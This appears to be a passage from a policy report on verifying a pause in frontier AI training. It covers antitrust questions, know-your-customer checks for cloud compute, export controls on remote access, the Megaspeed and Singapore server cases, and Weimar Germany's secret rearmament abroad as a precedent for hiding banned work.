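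Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. Firms that agree to a pause would also get little protection from the fact that it doesn't fix prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to limit how well their cars cleaned diesel exhaust.

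Supporters of a joint pause can argue that it would resemble a safety standard, and courts often weigh the benefits of industry standards against their harms. This argument is stronger if the limit is narrow and temporary, an independent body sets it, and companies give their data to a verifier rather than to each other. A licence clause is easier to defend than a general agreement, as long as it restricts only what a partner does with the developer's weights. If OpenAI used a licence to stop Microsoft from training its own models from scratch, a court could treat the clause as an agreement between competitors.

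Companies can also ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, though a favourable answer does not prevent private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act offers more protection, because it lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Each company could also pause without an understanding with the others, but then it could not count on them to do the same. If a government ordered the pause, the antitrust objection would largely disappear, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with each other.

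## Renting compute under another name, and know-your-customer rules

Even without a partner that has its own model, a pausing developer could rent AI chips by the hour from a cloud provider through a front company, a firm that buys or rents on behalf of someone whose identity it hides. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which banks have followed for decades, require a supplier to establish who its customer is and who is behind it.

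### What a cloud provider can see

A provider learns a lot about a large customer through ordinary business. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, explain that anyone who wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team in advance. The provider then has a contract and a source of payment. Because it bills by the hour, it knows how many chips the customer used, of which type and for how long. It also knows how the customer wanted the chips networked, and a tightly linked cluster suggests training.

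Chip-hours convert easily to FLOP. The 10^26 FLOP run that would keep 30,000 H100s busy for 98 days takes

30,000 chips × 98 days × 24 hours ≈ 70 million chip-hours.

At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs $140 million. No provider would overlook a customer of that size.

But the provider usually can't see what the chips are computing. It promises customers privacy in its contracts, and some providers offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggested that patterns in network traffic might help to distinguish training from inference, but left this to future research. RL makes the distinction harder because it uses inference to generate the model's attempts at tasks. Even a provider that recognised a training run would not know who would receive the weights.

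### The steps of a KYC check

KYC in banking has five main steps, which Egan and Heim adapt to computing:

1. Identification: the customer supplies its name, proof of incorporation, address and directors, and the provider checks these against official registers.
2. Beneficial ownership: the provider finds out which people ultimately own or control the customer. The US Treasury's definition includes anyone who has substantial control or owns at least 25%.
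3. Risk rating: the provider looks harder at customers with warning signs, such as unexplained funding or an order far larger than their business would need.
4. Continued monitoring: the provider compares what the customer does with what it said it would do.
5. Reporting: the provider tells the government about suspicious customers.

Suppliers may neglect all five if nobody punishes them for it. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Cloud providers, like banks, have a reason to avoid asking awkward questions, because a frontier-scale customer brings in a lot of money. Some also have stakes in AI companies that could lose value if they exposed a breach of the pause. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic.

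### Proposals and rules since 2021

Egan and Heim proposed that the US Commerce Department require know-your-customer checks for customers above a set amount of computing, at first roughly what it took to train GPT-4. Only a handful of customers would have reached that threshold in 2023. Providers would track each customer's total use, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached the threshold without passing the checks. They would also investigate any company to which a customer sublet its chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argued that providers should verify what customers do and act against those who break the rules, as well as keep records.

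The US government had already started work on similar rules. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce proposed a rule covering both duties in January 2024, but had not finalized it when Biden left office. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back, which removed the basis for the training reports, but left in place his own 2021 order, the basis for the identity checks.

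BIS had long advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, so a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could often rent one abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences for remote access. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In mid-November, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) still described it as "proposed". Unless the Senate passes it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a push to put stricter chip controls into the year-end defence bill.

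BIS now also applies KYC requirements to chip sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, allows case-by-case approval for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The applicant must describe the KYC procedures that the final recipient will use to prevent unauthorised remote access, and list any intended remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. If the recipient rents out the chips, the applicant must verify that the recipient will not pass on weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. In November BIS extended this approach with its remote-access rule. Jones Day explain that the rule requires suppliers to ask foreign data centres about their customers.

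These measures would need changes before they could support a pause, because they are aimed at foreign customers. The 2024 proposal would not have required checks on a front company registered in Delaware. Under the January 2026 rule, an American developer that rented H200s in Shanghai through an American front company would not have to appear on the list of remote users. A verifier would want a list of every large user, regardless of nationality.

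### Megaspeed

A company can become a very large customer before anyone establishes who is behind it. One example is Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that builds data centres and rents out their computing power. CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* reports that Megaspeed and its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, bought $4.8 billion of Nvidia equipment in three years. If each H100-equivalent cost $40,000, including its share of the server, that would buy about 120,000, enough to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 24 days. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which the company denies.

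Megaspeed began in 2015 as a subsidiary of a Chinese video game developer. In March 2023 a shell company in the British Virgin Islands bought and renamed it. By the end of October it belonged to Swiftdata, a firm whose director was based in China. Cheong and Lim (2025), in *The Megaspeed Mystery*, tried to trace the Singaporean businessman behind the company. The address of his investment firm was a co-working space that had no record of the firm. He has since issued statements as Megaspeed's chief executive.

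Reporters who visited the Singapore headquarters in late 2025 found few or no staff, although the company's LinkedIn profile listed 201 to 500 employees. This alone is weak evidence, because a cloud company can keep its chips and technicians elsewhere. Speedmatrix rents space in Malaysian data centres and brings its own servers, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*.

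The question of who controlled Megaspeed is more troubling for KYC. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that a former chief executive was a director only from March to November 2023, but Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. A supplier that relied on the list of directors would have missed her for almost two years. Singapore police found insufficient evidence that she had committed any offence over the company's server declarations, but assessed that she had given them inaccurate information to downplay her role.

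In 2024 Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, lent Megaspeed money through Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as collateral, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). A lender with that much collateral may have influence without owning any shares. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department has since taken over the criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026, almost a year and a half after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, the Commerce Department added the company and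 six linked companies to the Entity List. The listing restricts new purchases but does not remove the chips Megaspeed already has.

Megaspeed has said that inspections by US and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers. Malaysia's trade ministry replied that its visits were routine monitoring and had not cleared anyone. The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Megaspeed hired a US law firm in November 2026 to count all its chips and check its compliance. If the law firm publishes the chips' serial numbers and locations, the count could settle much of the dispute.

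### The 917 servers

The main allegation in a separate Singapore case is that, between November 2023 and February 2025, officers of three related companies, the Aperia Group, falsely told their suppliers Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers (Singapore Police Force, *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges*, 2026). Another defendant allegedly told Super Micro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would hold servers and lease them to others.

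In November 2026 prosecutors charged two more companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, and an officer of both. They allege that the companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, with reason to believe the servers were the proceeds of fraud (CNA, *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy*). That brought the total charged to five people and six companies. The cases are pending. The officer's lawyer told the court that his client was cooperating.

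Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that the servers were worth over $100 million and that the authorities do not claim all of them contained Nvidia chips. If each server had held eight H100s, there would have been 7,336 chips in total. Those chips would have needed 13 months for a 10^26 FLOP run but four days for 10^24 FLOP of RL. The true capacity was probably smaller, because an average of about $109,000 per server is well below the usual price of a machine with eight H100s.

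### Where a check could have caught them

Both cases concern the purchase of hardware, but a server maker can follow the same steps as a cloud provider.

| KYC step | Megaspeed | The 917 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A former games company with few visible staff was ordering billions of dollars of chips | Probably nothing, since Aperia was a registered business |
| Beneficial ownership | The company had three successive owners in 2023, one of them an offshore shell | Little, since the alleged lie was about the end user |
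| Risk rating | Very fast growth, and later a loan secured on the whole Malaysian business | Large orders from a company that might not have had anywhere to run them |
| Continued monitoring | A count of installed chips against chips sold | A visit to see whether Aperia still had the servers |
| Reporting | A supplier's report could have reached both governments early | A supplier's report could have started the inquiry |

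Continued monitoring seems the most promising step, because a count of installed hardware does not depend on the customer's honesty. In the server case, the alleged resales continued for about nine months, at an average of 22 servers each. A single visit during that time could have found empty racks. But the investigation started with an anonymous tip-off to the Singapore authorities, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. It is not publicly known whether Nvidia had doubts about Megaspeed before investigators asked for its records. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly asked whether Nvidia knew its client.

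Reports are of little use if governments don't share them. Singapore police began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025, but Singapore didn't learn that the US was also interested in the company until US officials came to inspect it on 24 June, more than four months later. Singapore also needed records from Super Micro, an American company, and told the US authorities that it had received only "limited cooperation". In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*, the minister said "we have no visibility beyond our borders".

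A cloud provider that is itself a front company would be checking its own tenants, and it would have every reason to approve them. The chip seller or the verifier would then have to get the tenant list and confirm it independently.

### A trusted customer acting for the developer

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks work best on customers who look suspicious. A well-known software company with its own AI team could rent 30,000 H100s for 98 days, truthfully say that it is training a large model, and give the finished weights to a pausing developer. It would pass every check because its name is real, its owners are public, its credit is excellent and its use of the chips matches its stated purpose. KYC establishes who the customer is but not who will get the model, which is what the verifier needs to know.

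The obvious fix is to require large customers to declare who directs the run, who pays for it and who will receive the weights. The condition on weights in the January 2026 chip rule is a precedent. A declaration won't reveal by itself that a customer is lying, but it makes lying a crime. Singapore's prosecutors could bring fraud charges because buyers had allegedly made false statements about end users, and each charge carries up to 20 years in prison. An engineer who knows the declaration is false also has a specific false statement to report, and Egan and Heim suggest rewarding whistleblowers.

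The verifier can also look for signs of the same run in the developer's accounts. Someone has to pay $140 million for the chips, and if the developer does, its accounts should show payments to a company it has no obvious reason to pay. Payment in kind is harder to spot. The developer might give the software company shares or cheap access to its models, so an auditor would have to examine share deals and large discounts as well as invoices. The provider may also be able to see whether the developer's staff hold administrator accounts on the rented cluster.

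### One customer with several providers

If know-your-customer rules applied only to customers who use more than 10^26 FLOP at one provider, a customer could use 4 × 10^25 FLOP at each of three providers, or 1.2 × 10^26 in total, and no provider would have to check it. Banks call this structuring. When US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split their deposits into smaller ones to avoid the reports, and the law now makes that a crime.

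Egan and Heim thought engineering constraints would discourage developers from splitting work across providers, because developers prefer one large cluster with fast connections. That is still true of ordinary pretraining, but fast connections matter less for separate RL experiments, which can run at different providers without being linked.

Providers could compare customer lists, but they compete with each other, and antitrust law may restrict what they share. Egan and Heim cite a precedent from cybersecurity, where the US antitrust authorities have said that properly designed sharing of threat information is unlikely to raise concerns. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. If a customer rents through a different front company at each provider, the names won't match, so the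 providers would have to compare beneficial owners too.

It would be simpler for every provider to report to the verifier, which would add up the totals, so the providers would exchange nothing with each other. The verifier could also check customers and their owners against the pausing developer's list of affiliates, which providers would not normally have.

This only works if the reporting threshold is far below the limit on training. A customer can rent 10^24 FLOP for about $1.4 million, and many ordinary businesses might spend that much. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be either far above their threshold or nowhere near it, so that few would need checking. A pause that also covers RL would lose much of that advantage. Two tiers would help. Providers would report only the customer's identity, owners and chip-hours above 10^24 FLOP, and would investigate fully only at much larger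 totals.

### Privacy, cost and gaps in coverage

Cloud customers have good reasons to keep their work private, and a rule that let providers read their code or data would drive some of them away. Basic know-your-customer checks avoid this because they rely on contracts and billing records that providers already hold. Asking customers who will receive the model weights is more intrusive. The provider could pass the answer to the verifier under seal, and the verifier could ask for technical proof of what the customer trained only when the information it had was inconsistent.

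KYC is expensive for banks, which have to check millions of customers. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of $40.7 billion for financial crime compliance in the United States in 2022. But if a thorough investigation of a compute customer cost $1 million, it would add less than 1% to a $140 million rental. It would make no sense for a $1.4 million rental, which is another reason for the lighter tier.

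It is hard to check who ultimately owns a company where ownership registers are weak. Egan and Heim expected a new US register, due to open in January 2024, to help expose shell companies. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, the most convenient place for an American developer to set up a front company. As with affiliates, the burden of proof could fall on the customer, so that a company would get no large cluster unless it showed who owns it and where its money comes from. A nominee who poses as the owner and has the papers to support it could still pass this check. But there are so few very large customers that the verifier could investigate each of them directly.

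The rule also has to cover enough providers. Companies that train on their own chips have no cloud provider to check them, and Egan and Heim suggest extending the duty to record large uses of computing to in-house clusters. A foreign provider may be outside the verifier's jurisdiction. Chip makers could refuse to supply providers that don't carry out KYC, much as BIS now requires for H200 sales to China. That would give the verifier influence over any provider that needs more chips, but much less over one that already has enough.

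## Training in clusters abroad

An American inspector's right to enter a data centre in Virginia does not extend to Malaysia. A regulator can enter buildings, demand records and punish refusals at home, but abroad it mostly depends on the host government's help. The developer's engineers, however, can use a network connection to start a training run on another continent, fix its faults and copy the finished weights home.

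Training abroad only partly protects a developer from US law. A US law could forbid an American company from training anywhere in the world, and a US court can often make a parent company produce documents that its foreign subsidiary holds. But a court order works best against a site that the verifier already knows about. An undeclared site abroad leaves few traces in the United States, particularly if a local company owns both the building and the chips.

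### Chinese developers in Singapore and Malaysia

Chinese developers have already trained large models in clusters abroad, although they did so to get around a chip shortage, not a pause. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, summarises a 2025 Financial Times report that the two companies were training their latest language models partly in Singapore and Malaysia. People with direct knowledge of the training told the newspaper that it had been moving offshore since April 2025, when the US tightened controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Chinese companies typically signed long leases with foreign operators, who kept legal control of the hardware. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reportedly still trained in China because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the latest bans.

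At the time, these leases appeared to be legal, because BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 opinion that BIS reaffirmed in 2014. A 2023 rule banned exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that it did not expressly cover renting. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses. BIS did not ban the practice outright.

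BIS has since claimed that some of these arrangements always needed a licence. According to WilmerHale, BIS gave the example of a Chinese company that uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and advised companies in violation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review objects that BIS is applying the ban retroactively.

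The public learned about the training from leaks to a newspaper, months after the shift began. A developer that leased chips in the same way to evade a pause might hide its training for at least as long, since it would have more reason to keep the work secret.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS closed much of this gap with section 744.24 of its export regulations, which took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the centre will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another restricted country. Jones Day explain that, under BIS's definition, being aware of a high probability that the centre will do this counts as knowing.

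BIS set the threshold at 12 million total processing performance (TPP), its unit for the computing power of chips. An H100 has about 15,800 TPP, so the threshold comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s,

which press reports round to 750. BIS counts the computing power that restricted customers can use, not the size of the whole data centre. A campus with 100,000 chips therefore needs no licence under this rule if its Chinese customers can use only a few hundred of them.

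BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by giving a customer 500 H100s in each of two connected buildings. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also depends on whom the direct customer is working for, so it covers a Singaporean firm that trains a model for a Chinese company.

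National Law Review (2026) explains that BIS expects sellers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, the seller has to resolve the problem before shipping.

The duties continue after delivery. If a data centre later starts supplying restricted customers above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence even for chips it already has. WilmerHale notes that this applies to an operator that played no part in importing the chips. A pause needs a similar duty, because a developer could buy a foreign cluster to serve customers and switch it to training a year later.

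Data centres that were already supplying restricted customers have 90 days to get a licence. According to Lin Feng, BIS said in guidance issued on 1 December that the deadline is 17 February 2027 and that it would decide each request on its merits. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a further licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates that exempts transactions involving only preapproved companies.

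### What 750 H100s can train

At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s do about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP per day. They would take about 39 days to do 10^24 FLOP, which may be enough for useful RL, and more than ten years to do 10^26 FLOP. A pause that covered only pretraining could therefore use a much higher threshold, since a 10^26 FLOP run would still take more than six months on 15,000 H100s. If the pause also covered RL, even a threshold of 750 H100s might be too high.

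The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, had a looser limit. It would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP of chips per calendar year without an individual licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s a year, or 5,100 over three years. The new threshold applies to the computing power available to restricted customers at any one time, so they can't get around it by spreading deliveries over several years.

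### Early effects

Two Chinese developers have reportedly run into delays or expect them, but there is still little evidence that the rule is responsible. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on anonymous sources, attributes the delay partly to American companies' safeguards against distillation. One source said the new restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule took effect only in the second half of November, so it is unlikely to explain why the model was already late.

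Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its training capacity and prefers overseas providers. Its major releases normally come about six months apart. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that the company expected that gap to grow to 12 months or longer if it lost all overseas access, and that capacity in China could not make up the difference.

The Information reported that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal to rent Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Moonshot declined to comment. At $2 per H100-equivalent hour, $150 million would buy about 75 million chip-hours, slightly more than a 10^26 FLOP run needs. If the report is right and Moonshot dropped the deal because of the rule, the rule has already stopped one customer from renting enough computing power for a frontier-scale run.

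The Business Times also reports that Moonshot was trying to rent more computing power in Europe. A European operator would still need a licence to supply Moonshot above the threshold, but chips going to most of Europe do not need the additional country licence that now applies in Malaysia. A verifier should expect a pausing developer to try another host country in the same way if the first starts asking questions.

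Moonshot also planned to approach Chinese chipmakers, whose products would put its training further out of BIS's reach. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Lin Feng that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Chinese chips would be riskier for an American developer, because BIS warned in 2025 that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere could violate US export rules.

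### Doubts about BIS's authority

Lawyers at WilmerHale conclude that it is unclear whether existing law authorises BIS to issue every part of the rule. BIS had itself supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to control remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill.

US export law lets BIS control the transfer of goods within a foreign country. BIS now treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer, even if the chips stay in the same rack. If a court rejected this interpretation, BIS could probably still block new shipments that it knew were for a prohibited use, but it would lose much of its control over chips that operators already have.

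Existing operators may also face few consequences if they ignore the February deadline. They would risk "future export restrictions", but an operator that already has enough chips could decide to accept that. WilmerHale also point out that the rule does not identify which prohibition a licence would exempt operators from. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the rule.

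### A US developer's own clusters

If OpenAI or Google paused at home and moved its training to its own cluster abroad, Section 744.24 would not require a licence, because the rule applies to customers with headquarters in restricted countries. Data centres run by American companies are not exempt, but the rule affects them only if they serve those customers.

The licence requirement for the five countries does not apply to American recipients either, or to subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. In return, suppliers must send BIS monthly reports. According to National Law Review, each report must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, the quantity, the total TPP and the date. If an American developer received 30,000 H100s in Malaysia, the reports would list about 474 million TPP under its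 parent's name.

A verifier could use these reports to add up each parent company's chips and look for sites the company had not declared. The reports come from the supplier, so a developer could not hide a delivery just by leaving it out of its own declaration. But they go to BIS, which would have to agree to share them, and they cover only a small part of what a verifier needs.

| US developer's foreign cluster | Licence needed for the chips? | What BIS would learn |
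|---|---|---|
| New chips of its own in Malaysia | No | Quantity, type, destination and ultimate parent, from monthly reports |
| Its own chips that reached Malaysia before the rule | No | Nothing from the monthly reports |
| New chips of its own in Finland | No | Nothing from the monthly reports |
| New chips rented from a Malaysian operator | Yes, for the operator's purchase | Details of the operator, and perhaps of its customers |
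| New chips in the United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless every party has prior approval | Details of the parties, from the application or approval |

The monthly reports would not show whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions. A rented cluster is even harder to spot, because the operator's customer checks are meant to find Chinese owners, and an American developer would pass them under its own name.

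American developers have large plans abroad. The Emirati company G42 builds OpenAI's 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to Freedom Bunker's *In Massive Blow To Google, Trump Threatens “Tremendous Tax”* (2026). If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a gigawatt could power about 700,000 of them, enough to do 10^26 FLOP in about four days. Google has committed €13 billion to Finland, much of it for data centres. TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* mentions plans by Meta and Anthropic in Canada.

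A foreign site is not suspicious in itself. IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) lists ordinary reasons to build abroad, such as shorter delays for nearby users, local data requirements and electricity supply. The companies announced these projects themselves, so a verifier already knows where to look, but it would still need access to find out whether a cluster built to serve customers had switched to training.

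US regulations briefly included a better model for disclosure. Under the Diffusion Rule, an American company could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world. The conditions required the company to give BIS 60 days' notice before building in a new country or moving chips between countries under the authorisation. CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces US trade regulations, still carried these conditions in August 2026.

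The company also had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and certain allied countries. The total included chips owned by its parents and subsidiaries, so to prove compliance, the company would have had to count the group's chips worldwide. A verifier would want a similar inventory. However, the authorisation was optional, and BIS removed the whole scheme in November 2026. A pause could bring back the notice and the count without the 75% requirement.

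### What host governments ask for

Host governments know some things about a data centre that BIS does not, but their rules mostly serve purposes other than monitoring training. In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips, or moving them through the country, needed a permit and had to give 30 days' notice. This helps to catch smugglers but does not require a data centre in Malaysia to report what it trains or for whom.

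Large sites are easier to locate from electricity and planning records. A cluster of 30,000 H100s needs roughly 40 megawatts, so its owner must deal with a power company, and usually a planning office, to build it. Since 2024, EU rules have required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year. The rules cover sites with only a few hundred H100s, but they don't require operators to name their customers or describe their customers' work.

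Host governments can also stop a project. Finland ordered Google's local company to suspend work at two sites after it had cleared more than 300 hectares of forest without a mandatory environmental assessment, according to Freedom Bunker. Google admitted it had "fallen short of our own high standards". Finland could act because Google had broken Finnish environmental law, but it would have needed a different law to intervene if Google had broken a promise to pause training.

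A host country also has reasons not to investigate closely, since it wants the investment and has not itself promised to stop training. The US government can put pressure on it. For example, BIS threatens import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule. But a verifier can count on similar pressure only if the US government supports the pause.

Part of the solution is to make access a condition of the pause. The developer could promise to admit the verifier to every site it uses, at home or abroad, and to sign only leases that allow this. The host government could still refuse the inspectors visas, in which case the developer would have to stop using the site or lose the verifier's confirmation that it had paused.

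### The threatened tax on foreign data centres

On 20 November 2026, the day after the BIS rule took effect, President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad. He told reporters, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries", then said they could do so but would face "a tremendous tax". *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Trump gave no details and had not yet told his own officials. His stated aims were to keep jobs in the United States and stay ahead of China, not to make a pause easier to check.

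Trump may not be able to impose such a tax alone. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and he did not name a law that would authorise the charge. According to IBTimes UK, the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that one emergency-powers law does not let a president impose tariffs. The outlet adds that a data centre in Finland is not an import.

If Congress passed such a tax, it could help a verifier. Companies would probably build more new clusters in the United States, where one legal system would govern entry to sites and access to records. They would also have to declare their foreign data centres to the tax authorities, which would create a list of sites, and they would face penalties for leaving one out. A tax on new construction would do little about sites that already exist.

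A tax on building abroad could also lead developers to rent abroad instead. G42, not OpenAI, is building the cluster in Abu Dhabi, so a tax on American builders might not cover it. More such arrangements would make a verifier's work harder, because the developer's name would no longer be on the building permit or the chip order.

Keeping the clusters in the United States would suit an American regulator best. But an international verifier, or one working for another government, would then depend on the US government for access to nearly every site.

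## Weimar Germany's secret rearmament in the Soviet Union

Germany in the 1920s is probably the closest historical precedent for moving banned work to a country that inspectors cannot enter. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having military aircraft, tanks, poison gas or submarines, and Allied inspectors could go anywhere in Germany to check. But until 1933 the German armed forces, the Reichswehr, trained pilots and tank officers and tested new weapons in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors had no right to go.

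### What the treaty banned and where the inspectors could go

The treaty cut the German army to 100,000 men, including 4,000 officers, and abolished its general staff. Some of the treaty's weapons bans applied only on German soil. For example, it forbade building or acquiring submarines "in Germany", which arguably left a German shipyard free to design one in the Netherlands. But the ban on an air force covered Germany's armed forces wherever they were, so a German military flying school in Russia still broke the treaty. Germany also agreed not to send military missions abroad.

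An Inter-Allied control commission enforced these terms from 1920. Its officers supervised the dismantling of arms factories, the destruction of weapons and the conversion of plants to civilian production. They could visit any place in Germany as often as they liked, and the German government had to help them.

The inspectors missed a good deal even inside Germany, where the army hid weapons and kept its general staff going under another name. But they made it hard to run an aircraft or tank factory there. Ian Ona Johnson, a historian at the University of Notre Dame, has studied the German and Russian archives. His *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration* explains that Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army from 1920 to 1926, wanted to move this production to Soviet Russia because the inspectors were demilitarising German firms.

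### Rapallo and the contracts

Both governments opposed the peace settlement, and both wanted to destroy Poland, which lay between them. In 1919 Seeckt sent an envoy to Moscow, but his plane crash-landed in Lithuania, where the authorities detained him with sensitive German military papers. A German officer broke him out of jail before the Allies could get the papers, according to *Sowing the Wind*, an earlier article by Johnson in War on the Rocks. The envoy reached Moscow on a later attempt, in August 1920, and opened talks with Leon Trotsky, the head of the Red Army. In 1921 the Reichswehr set up a secret office, Special Group Russia, to manage the relationship.

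Germany and Soviet Russia restored normal relations in the Treaty of Rapallo in April 1922. HistoryNet claims that secret provisions of this treaty set up the weapons factories and military schools. *Reichswehr und Rote Armee* (1953) is a memoir by Speidel, an officer who worked on the secret programme from 1927. Its editor's preface denies that Rapallo had a secret annex or led to a formal military treaty. The preface is more convincing because it cites a letter from Seeckt showing that the two armies had no agreement in May 1922. Hale (1989) argues that the Reichswehr was involved in bringing the treaty about, which could be true even if the treaty had no secret clauses.

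The two sides instead signed a separate contract for each project, so an Allied investigator looking for a military pact would not have found one. They signed a contract with the aircraft maker Junkers in November 1922, followed by contracts for a flying school in April 1925, gas research in August 1926 and a tank school in December 1926.

The military contracts were also hard to tell apart from ordinary trade. Under the Soviet "concession" system, a foreign company could lease and run a Soviet factory, mine or farm and share the profits with the state. Johnson reports that the Red Army's negotiators worked on 255 concessions or technical aid agreements with German firms over twelve years, including some for industrial farms.

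The Reichswehr used cover companies too. One of them, GEFU ("Company for the Promotion of Commercial Enterprises"), had offices in Berlin and Moscow. It helped build up the Soviet arms industry and supply the Reichswehr with artillery shells, and in 1925 it became WIKO. German gas scientists travelled to Russia as employees of a firm that supposedly dealt in agricultural products. The Reichswehr paid for much of this from funds it hid from its own government. Speidel recalled that the participants destroyed most of the paperwork as they went.

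### The sites

| Site | Purpose | Dates | German personnel | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fili, near Moscow | Junkers aircraft factory | From 1923 | Company managers and engineers | Military aircraft |
| Lipetsk | Flying school and test centre | Contract in 1925, training from 1926 to 1933 | About 120 fighter pilots, 300 ground crew and 450 other staff | Dutch Fokker fighters, then German prototypes |
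| Kama, near Kazan | Tank school and test centre | Contract in 1926, open from 1929 to 1933 | About 30 tank specialists | Prototype tanks from Krupp, Daimler and others |
| Podosinki, then Tomka | Gas research | From 1926 to 1931 or 1933 | A team of chemists and other scientists | Gas sprayed from aircraft |

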